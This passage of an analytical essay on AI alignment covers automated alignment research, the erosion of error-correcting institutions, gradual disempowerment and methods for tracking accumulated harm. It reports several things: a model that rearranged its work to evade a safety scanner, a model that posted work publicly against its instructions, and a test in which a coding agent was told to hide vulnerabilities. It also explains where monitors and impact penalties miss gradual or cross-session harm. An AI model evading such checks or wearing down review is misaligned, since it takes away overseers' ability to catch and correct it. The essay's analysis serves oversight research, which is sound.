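An obvious reply is that science has always contained shared errors and has progressed anyway. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to give it up. On this view, automated research does not have to be right the first time, as long as it goes through enough rounds of testing and criticism.

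Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration often works, but point out that it works best where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology. Correction can also be slow even after somebody has found the error. *Post retraction citations in context* follows a 2010 paper that its authors withdrew in 2014 because of misrepresented images. Other papers continued to cite it in 2015 and 2016, and most of the 33 citations that could be examined were positive.

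Their main answer is that alignment lacks safe feedback. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may learn of the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system, when it may be too late to correct anything. The deployment decision is therefore high-stakes, even if each piece of research behind it was low-stakes. Continual retraining does not solve this, because it does not correct errors that the training signal misses.

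Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His 2025 proposal for automating alignment research is one of several that Bowkis and colleagues drew on. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers interpret results and then test their interpretations with new experiments. People have to judge a third kind, which he calls conceptual, almost entirely by thought and argument, as in philosophy.

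Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is like ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. Once agents can do experimental alignment research reliably, developers could have them run many experiments on oversight methods and use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. He grants that any argument for deploying a system is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgment of risk. He and Bowkis and colleagues agree about what is difficult, but he expects experiments to reduce the difficulty much further.

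One critic of Carlsmith's view doubts that experimental work can do without conceptual insight. He had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and found estimates of about one and about ten milliseconds. Both measurements are repeatable, but one probably timed how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, which is a different process. Repeating either experiment would never reveal this. Carlsmith replied that once somebody proposes this explanation, researchers can test it. The critic answered that people can check an agent's claim that a study is missing something, but have no similar way to check its claim that the study is missing nothing.

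### Discounting the evidence

Some readers of Bowkis and colleagues' paper think it exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. One of them expects people to notice that AI-produced research contains bad work, without knowing exactly where, and to trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then move opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would be wasted effort, and decision-makers would mostly keep their existing beliefs.

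Whether this helps depends on how people apply the discount. In the illustrative example, suppose the developer counts each study as 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten studies still come to about 58 to 1, well above the correct 4 to 1, and a hundred come to more than 10¹⁷ to 1. She has to limit the combined weight she gives the studies, and the right limit depends on how likely they are to share a false assumption. The safety of staying close to prior beliefs also depends on how sound those beliefs are.

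Another critic objects that better ways of combining evidence would not have saved the banks in 2008, because nobody inside the system had a reason to question how the problem was framed. He wants automated research to be able to reframe problems and to bring in outsiders who see them differently. A reader who works on testing physical machines is more optimistic. Engineers in his field have ways to measure whether their tests have covered the situations that matter, and he thinks these could replace some of the unaided judgment, though he accepts that they would not help to combine correlated evidence.

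Bowkis and colleagues do not claim to have a solution either. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can check this only if they can judge the harder tasks. Methods such as debate divide a hard question into easier ones, usually so that the answers fit together as steps in a deductive argument. In a safety assessment, however, each of these answers is a probability, and the overall answer depends on how their errors are related.

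One of their proposals is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. The studies would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. People would have fewer results to combine, but if the original papers share a false assumption, the studies that best predict their conclusions are likely to share it too.

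## Damage to the institutions that correct errors

Reviewers, auditors, courts, journalists, voters and the developer's own staff help find and repair errors. Correction capacity is the number of errors they can find and repair in a given period. Errors can reduce this capacity, which makes later errors last longer and do more harm.

Christiano's low-stakes setting rules out AI systems that can corrupt their training quickly, but not the slow deterioration "in a thousand tiny pieces" that he warned of. If some of that deterioration weakens oversight, the latency k grows during the run. The adaptation term, ρk√T, is sublinear in T when k is constant, but if k grows as √T, the term grows in proportion to T and the average harm per action stops falling. In the earlier numerical example, raising k from 10 to 1,000 would raise the term after a million steps from 0.01 to 1, where 1 represents everything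 the system could destroy.

### Small decisions that nobody adds up

Economists have long known that a series of small choices can lead people to a result they would have rejected. Kahn (1966) named the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions*. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints, he imagines a hundred consumers who each choose option x. The market responds with a large change, X, which is the sum of their choices. The consumers might have voted against X if asked. Kahn blames "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose.

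Suppose a railway costs 20,000 a year to run, and each of a town's 1,000 residents would pay 30 a year to have trains available when the roads are icy. Together they value the railway at 30,000, so it is worth keeping. But the railway sells only single tickets, and on an ordinary day most people prefer to drive. Ticket sales bring in 10,000, so the railway closes. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a summary for students, concludes that only a government can put the large choice to voters, but that governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

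An overseer who approves an agent's requests one at a time is in much the same position as the residents. The agent might ask to skip the second review of a routine change, which saves ten minutes and risks almost nothing. After a thousand such approvals the second reviewers have little to do, so the company gives them other work. Nobody decided to abolish second reviews, but the company no longer has them when an unusual change arrives.

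### A model of repair

A simple illustrative model shows how a small increase in errors can overwhelm repair. Let D be the damage that nobody has repaired yet. Each period, new errors add e to it and repair removes

0.2 · D(1 − D/100),

or nothing once D reaches 100. Repair increases at first, because more damage gives the repairers more to find. It peaks at 5 per period when D is 50, then declines because the damage has weakened the repairers themselves.

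Suppose each error adds 0.1 to the damage. People can then repair at most 50 errors per period. The table compares a system that makes 49 errors per period with one that makes 51, both starting with no damage.

| Periods | Damage with 49 errors per period (e = 4.9) | Damage with 51 errors per period (e = 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 35 |
| 50 | 40 | 44 |
| 100 | 42 | 50 |
| 150 | 43 | 56 |
| 200 | 43 | 91 |

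With 49 errors, damage settles near 43. With 51, it stays between 40 and 60 for about 135 periods, because new damage exceeds repair by only 0.1 per period at the slowest point. It then accelerates, passes 100 soon after period 200 and keeps growing without limit.

A developer could not predict this from the figures for single errors, since every error in both columns adds 0.1. The error rate is hardly more useful. If the system takes 10,000 actions per period, the rates are 0.49 and 0.51 percent, and a developer would need about two million actions at each rate to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. Collecting that many would take almost 200 periods, and by then the damage in the right-hand column is close to 91.

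Errors last longer as damage accumulates. At damage level D, people repair a fraction 0.2(1 − D/100) of the damage per period, so a piece of damage lasts about 5/(1 − D/100) periods. That is 5 periods at the start, 10 when D is 50 and 56 when D is 91. If damage does harm in every period it remains, an error's one-step loss grows in proportion to that duration, while its immediate harm stays at 0.1.

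Christiano's accounting therefore still gives the right total, but it may attribute the harm to unexpected actions. An agent that only weakens its reviewers may have a one-step loss close to zero, since the reviewers would have little to correct if the system behaved well from then on. The harm is counted in the one-step losses of later errors, which those reviewers would otherwise have caught. A developer who measured ρ while the reviewers were still effective will have set it too low.

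### Overloaded reviewers

Reviewers can catch fewer errors without getting worse at their work. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a piece of software have 40 hours a week to check reports of security flaws, and each report takes an hour. They receive 40 reports a week, 10 of which describe real flaws, and they find all 10. AI tools then make reports much easier to write, and the volunteers receive 120 a week, 12 of which describe real flaws. If they cannot tell good reports from bad ones without checking them, they will check a third of the reports and find 4 real flaws on average.

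People have reported more real flaws than before, yet the volunteers find 60 percent fewer. Each useless report did no more harm than waste an hour of work, and before the increase the volunteers could have handled a few with a little overtime. The loss also compounds if unrepaired flaws cause emergencies that take up reviewing time, or if tired volunteers leave.

These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on the assumption that reviewers must pick reports at random. A filter that discarded three quarters of the useless reports and none of the real ones would leave 39 reports a week, which the volunteers could check in full. This would restore their capacity and let them benefit from the two extra flaws. To tell whether review is improving or getting worse, the maintainers would have to track how many real flaws they find per hour of work, because the number of reports is a poor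 measure of this.

### Skills that fade

People may also lose the skills they need to catch errors if an AI system usually does the work. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of examinations have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer or die of it, so a decline in this detection rate matters.

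*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

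At these rates, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted examinations. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. According to the review, a seasonal effect, a general trend or a change in the kind of patients could explain some or all of the drop. Three months on each side is also a short time to judge a skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they require no laboratory analysis.

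| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced group's rate was then 36.3 percent, but almost all of the apparent gain disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

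The two studies are more compatible than they seem. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. Their trial also cannot rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

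If the loss of skill is temporary, the danger lies in losing access to AI suddenly. A hospital whose AI fails overnight would depend on doctors who were using it the day before, so the Polish figures would be the relevant ones. A hospital that gives its doctors regular practice without AI might avoid most of the problem. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely in these examinations, though this does not show that skills will last. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI arrived, but they caution that doctors may have improved with time, which could hide a loss.

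### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on existential risk have applied similar reasoning to whole societies, where much less can be measured. An existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

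Kasirzadeh traces the second path through the economy, politics and the military. A small disturbance spreads from one system to another, feedback amplifies it, and at some point the whole network changes abruptly. For example, a government might expand AI surveillance, then respond to citizens' resistance with still more surveillance. In her main thought experiment, set in 2040, pollution of the information supply, attacks on power grids, mass surveillance and unemployment reinforce one another. Researchers already study each of these as an ordinary social harm of AI, so she argues that the usual division between social and existential risks is too sharp.

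The triggering event can be small. The repair model illustrates why if we assume that a sudden shock adds to the damage while errors continue at the same rate.

| Errors per period | Level where damage settles | Largest sudden shock from which it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 63 |
| 45 | 34 | 31 |
| 49 | 43 | 14 |

With 49 errors per period, a shock of 15 pushes the damage past 57, where repair can no longer keep up. At 30 errors per period, the same shock would be easy to absorb. The shock causes a collapse only because earlier errors have used up the margin, so an investigator who looked only at the trigger would attribute the collapse to a minor event and miss the errors that made it possible.

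Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that such a path is coherent but gives little evidence of how likely it is. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other research. Her diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, but the overall decline is part of her hypothesis and does not come from data.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society while it continues to function, and without any AI system trying to seize power. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well but are not guaranteed to keep doing so.

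Their next premise is that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because the systems depend on people to function. In the United States, wages and other pay for labor have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology has to leave enough of its followers alive and well to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

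If AI replaces human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the factory without the strikers. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, needs little from its citizens, and tends to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.

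The fifth premise is that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as it can correct failures. A state can regulate a failing market, for example, but tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape both policy and culture. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, but they would depend on the state's payments while the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so they would lose some of their political influence.

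People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, they remain rich, but their share of control shrinks as the economy grows. An overseer who scored each step by its immediate harm might then record every step as an improvement. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving many unable to afford necessities.

This would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Society is in a trap if both conditions hold, but at worst in a lock-in if people still have a realistic way to restore their influence.

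The early premises describe existing institutions, and rentier states give the third premise some historical support, but the rest of the argument is conjecture. The steady labor share shows that the economy has depended on workers, with no sign that this is ending. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could reveal a change, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much popular culture they produce, each as a share of the total.

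*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that at an early stage people might compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, well before they compete against independent AI agents. If such teams worked faster but their output reflected their members' values less faithfully, they could still win, and important work would drift away from what people care about. This too is a hypothesis about the economy, and conversations with chatbots alone cannot confirm it.

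### Would people notice and respond?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, doubts that everyone could lose power if AI systems did what their users wanted. Wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies and the computers, so the income would go to them. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would also have truthful and extremely capable assistants, which would warn them before they lost control. These leaders are few enough that they could probably agree to stop. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

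This is limited comfort for most people because, according to the notes, a small group of owners and officials might still end up with nearly all the power. The notes also describe how the warnings could fail. Many companies would compete to sell AI products, and customers would come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. A minority would still buy truthful assistants, but others would dismiss what those assistants say as an attack on their way of life.

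In online discussions of the paper, a defender replied that presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions more than they direct them. An assistant might also see the danger but be legally barred from advising on anything that could destabilize the government. Another participant imagined two rival groups that each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, with only the second requiring that its people stay in charge. He expected the first group to win but its people to lose control. A critic asked why only one group should survive, and expected shareholders and board members to protect their own power out of self-interest.

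Much here depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a group's growth, which neither side estimates. If it lowers growth by one percentage point a year, the group takes about 70 years to fall to half its rival's size, which leaves time for laws and treaties. If it lowers growth by ten points a year, that takes about seven years.

A comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that corrigible systems, which let people correct them, would solve this problem. Such systems would help the people who control them, but a citizen who controls no important system would still need another way to make those people listen.

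Politics might restore the balance without any help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible, because people interpret new technologies, organize for or against them and change their course. The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural resistance at length. They expect these measures to work mostly as stopgaps, since countries and companies that adopt them give up income and may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička does not predict a safe outcome either, and expects the conflicts over AI to be a major source of disruption.

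In the repair model, even a weak political response makes a large difference. Suppose public pressure prevents one error per period for every 10 units of damage. The system that would have made 51 errors per period then makes about 47, and damage settles near 38 instead of growing without limit.

However, the response has to come in time. The notes argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to act once they notice it. The model partly supports this. With 51 errors per period, preventing two of them each period would be enough to make damage start falling, but only during about the first 155 periods. By period 200, repair has become so weak that people would have to prevent more than 35.

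## Methods that track accumulated harm

In the repair model, every error adds the same damage, so a developer who studies errors one at a time cannot tell how close the system is to collapse. To respond in time, she has to measure a quantity that depends on the system's whole history. Several fields have methods for this, but each requires knowledge she may not have.

### Adding history to the state

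The most direct remedy is to make the past part of the description of the present. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In such a process, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and only the current state and action affect what happens next. The agent normally maximizes the sum of its rewards, but Nägele and colleagues let it maximize any function f of the whole list. They replace the reward at step t with

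r(t) = f(rewards up to and including step t) − f(rewards before step t),

and add to the state whatever information about the past, h, this calculation needs. The new rewards form a telescoping sum that equals f. Any policy therefore has the same expected total in both versions, and standard algorithms keep their guarantees.

In the earlier quadratic example, h is n, the number of errors so far, and the next error adds (2n + 1)/1,000,000 to the total harm. In the example with two copies of the customer records, h only has to record whether one copy is already gone.

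A small h is enough for some functions. The agent only has to remember one number to track the largest reward, the smallest reward or the product of all rewards. For other functions, it may need to remember every reward. Suppose an agent can make ten kinds of error, up to 100 times each. If harm depends only on how many errors of each kind occurred, there are about 10²⁰ combinations. If the order also matters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of just 100 errors.

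Larger states also slow learning, as in Plaut and colleagues' bounds for agents that ask a mentor for help. Those bounds would not apply if the thousandth error destroyed everything.

Nägele and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. It achieved a better trade-off between speed and its other goals than an agent trained on the sum of squared speeds. They also trained agents to invest so as to maximize the ratio of average return to volatility. These agents did better than agents trained on an additive approximation of that ratio in the years used for training, but not in later years.

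Other researchers optimize non-additive objectives directly. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies rewards with diminishing returns, where visiting a state is worth less if the agent has already visited similar ones. Harm that grows with every earlier error has the same mathematical form, because each error reduces the remaining value by more than the last. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result for this class of objectives in general. Realistic harms may not be among the hard cases, and the paper gives better guarantees when returns diminish only to a limited extent.

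*Global Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends convex reinforcement learning to objectives over whole trajectories. Convex reinforcement learning scores an agent by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so the score is the same whether the agent backs up data before or after wiping it, unless the state records the difference.

All of these methods require someone to supply the harm function and notice the errors it counts. Adding the error count n to the state leaves ρ unchanged, because the system can still reach the dangerous states. But the developer can see when the system is near them, so she could allow routine work after 10 errors and require human approval for every action after 900 errors.

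### Budgets that add up

Privacy research has a more complete solution. Suppose a company publishes the exact average salary of its 100 employees, which is 50,000, and later publishes the exact average for everyone except Ann, which is 49,800. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's salary, but anyone with both can calculate that Ann earns 69,800, so the harm is superadditive, meaning that the two releases together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

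Differential privacy limits how much answers computed from a dataset reveal about any one person by adding random noise to every answer. A method is ε-private if including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε-private methods are used k times on the same data, these factors multiply, so the exponents add and the total privacy loss is at most kε. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that no smaller bound holds in general without allowing a small chance of failure.

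With such an allowance, δ, the bound can be much lower. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the advanced composition theorem, which limits the total loss to

√(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

Because each noisy answer may point toward or away from the truth about a person, much of the evidence cancels out, as steps in a random walk do. This cancellation produces the square-root term, and the small average step toward the truth produces the other term. The example table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

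| Uses (k) | Simple sum (kε) | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 27 |

For a few uses, the simple sum gives a tighter bound. According to *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), the usual approximation that the loss grows roughly as ε√k holds while k is below 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. In much longer runs, the linear term dominates.

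An organization can set a total privacy budget, subtract the privacy loss from each query, and stop answering when nothing remains. This bound holds even if someone chooses each query based on earlier answers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) shows that assuming independent queries would not improve the bound.

AI harm has no comparable rule. An engineer sets ε by choosing how much noise to add, and can prove that it holds for any database. Nobody can prove a similar bound for an agent's next action. If each deletion in the records example is counted as the harm it would do alone, both count as zero and the budget never runs out. Counting ρ for each of T actions gives a valid total, ρT, but only if ρ holds in every situation the agent can reach. There is also no reason to expect the total to grow only with the square root of T, because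 later actions rarely cancel harmful ones.

A developer can still set a budget for things she can count, such as deletions, payments or new user accounts. All copies of an agent have to share one budget, since a thousand copies allowed five deletions each could make 5,000. She should restore the budget only when somebody has repaired the damage, not automatically each day.

### Penalties for side effects

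An impact penalty discourages an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires, and it doesn't need a list of forbidden changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β · d(s, s′) from the reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

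One choice for d is relative reachability. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once). The penalty is the average reduction over all states x:

d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states x with a set of other goals and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, which its designers may have failed to specify.

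Measures such as relative reachability can capture superadditive harm. If the measure ignores how long recovery takes, it assigns no penalty when the agent deletes the first of two copies of the customer records, because the agent could restore it from the second. It does penalize deleting the second copy, because the agent can then no longer reach any state that contains the records.

The result depends on the baseline state s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes by other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If s′ is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to be broken because the vase would have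 broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

A stepwise baseline includes all the agent's earlier changes. Suppose an agent deletes one document a day from an archive of 1,000. The penalty is the share of the archive lost relative to the baseline, and an overseer blocks any action with a penalty above 0.01. If the baseline is the starting state, she blocks the eleventh deletion. With the stepwise baseline, every deletion has a penalty of 0.001, so she blocks none of them and the archive is empty after 1,000 days. The stepwise penalties add up to the full loss, but the penalty for each deletion doesn't reflect the earlier losses.

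The agent might instead create a scheduled job that deletes a document every night. The deletions would then happen even if the agent did nothing, so they would become part of the stepwise baseline and carry no penalty. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare two forecasts, one with the latest action and one without, and penalize that action for the difference. However, they discount later effects. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a permanent change that begins 100 steps later counts for 37 percent of its full weight, and one that begins 1,000 steps later counts for 0.004 percent.

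In small grid worlds, agents using the stepwise baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the unwanted behaviors tested. But computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the idea to language models. Several weaker models score each proposed action and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. After each action, it adds η(loss − α) to λ, where η is the step size and α is the acceptable rate of violations. The system therefore becomes stricter after violations and more lenient after safe actions.

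In a test on 300 software tasks, the experimenters told a coding agent to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough solution about half the time. With α set to 5 percent, 5.0 percent of the accepted solutions contained a vulnerability, compared with 55 percent without oversight. The share of tasks solved fell from 29.0 to 14.3 percent, only slightly above the cautious default's 12.0 percent.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or less, even if an adversary picks the situations. Feedback delays of up to D steps add at most D to the total loss. But an average of 5 percent still allows 50,000 violations in a million actions. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. After 19 safe actions, λ is back where it was before the violation, although a vulnerability it introduced would still be in the code. Overman and Bayati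 acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a way to measure the value lost when a choice is no longer available. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should give extra weight to reversible options.

For example, suppose an archive costs 3 to store in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that somebody will need it in the second period, when it would be worth 20, and the company will learn whether this is so before that period begins. If saved storage costs count as gains, the choices are worth:

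| Choice now | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Keep it for both periods | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Keep it, then decide with the new information | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 |

The best choice is to wait, because the company can save the second period's storage cost if nobody needs the archive. Someone who compares only deleting with keeping will delete it. Being able to use the new information is worth 2.4 (6.4 minus 4). Waiting is best whenever the chance that somebody will need the archive is above about 18 percent, but someone who ignores what they could learn by waiting will delete it unless that chance is above 30 percent.

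Deleting the archive has a one-step loss of 0.4, since an aligned system would wait. An overseer who leaves out the value of learning would record a gain of 2. If an agent deletes 1,000 such archives, she would record a gain of 2,000 even though the company has lost 400.

The extra value exists only if the information arrives and somebody acts on it. If reviewers are too busy to look at the archive again, keeping it is worth 4 and deleting it is better. Waiting can close options too, as when a company delays a security update. The option values of duplicates can't simply be added, because each copy of the customer records has none while the other exists, so the overseer has to value the options that remain after all earlier deletions.

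### Reviewing whole sequences

An overseer can also review a run as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, an automatic scanner blocked a step, and the model rearranged its work so that the scanner no longer detected what it was doing. A check on individual actions can miss this because each one may look acceptable.

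OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be working around a limit, the monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them.

A monitor that reads everything can accumulate weak evidence. Suppose each step is 1.2 times as likely if the agent is working toward a forbidden outcome as it is otherwise. A monitor that needs a likelihood ratio of 20 to react would never react to a single step. But if the steps are independent evidence, the ratio after n steps is 1.2ⁿ, which passes 20 at the seventeenth step. The ratio would be much lower if every step looked suspicious for the same innocent reason.

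When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. However, the model did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replays, and the company chose the cases from failures it already knew about. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is encouraging, but that is a short period for observing rare events.

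A monitor that reads one session at a time cannot detect a pattern that spans several, such as a coding agent picking the solution that helps its hidden goal in 160 separate tasks. Pausing a model also cannot retrieve what it has already released. In one incident, a model posted its work to a public software project despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI soon withdrew the contribution, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The technique was useful, but a flawed one could have spread in the same way.

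### Warning signs of tipping points

If nobody knows where a threshold is, the system's own fluctuations may reveal that it is close. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, review a pattern called critical slowing down. Many systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. In a simple model, the distance y from the normal state changes as

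y(n + 1) = a · y(n) + random shock,

where a is close to 0 if recovery is fast and close to 1 if it is slow. As a rises, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation). The variance of y also rises, because it equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a².

The repair model behaves this way. The table shows how it responds to small random shocks around the level where damage settles.

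| Errors per period | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation (a) | Variance relative to shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 periods | 0.87 | 4.2 |
| 45 | 11 periods | 0.94 | 8.2 |
| 49 | 24 periods | 0.97 | 18 |

These signs reveal a danger that the damage per error does not show, but they are hard to measure by observation alone. By the usual statistical standards, telling an autocorrelation of 0.94 from one of 0.97 takes about 1,100 periods at each level, but at 51 errors per period the system collapses soon after period 200. Scheffer and colleagues suggest causing a small, safe disturbance and measuring the recovery directly, which a developer could do in a test copy of the system.

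Experimental evidence supports the theory. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how Carpenter and colleagues slowly increased predation in a Wisconsin lake until its ecosystem shifted. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the shift, as expected.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined a simulated population, an experiment with water fleas and an ancient climate record. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then simulated 500 records from each model. They compared two warning signs, rising variance and a statistical test of which model fits better.

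| Data | False alarms if the method catches 90% of transitions: variance | Same: model test | Transitions caught with 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40 points) | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas (16 points) | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ancient climate (121 points) | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

On two of the data sets, rising variance did hardly better than chance. The model test did much better on the climate record, but Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a best case because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the test assumes.

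Studying only past collapses can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated stable populations and selected 266 that had died out purely by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses too, because a population has to drift far from its normal size before it dies out. Investigators who study only failed AI deployments could overestimate the signals in the same way, so they should also examine similar deployments that did not fail.

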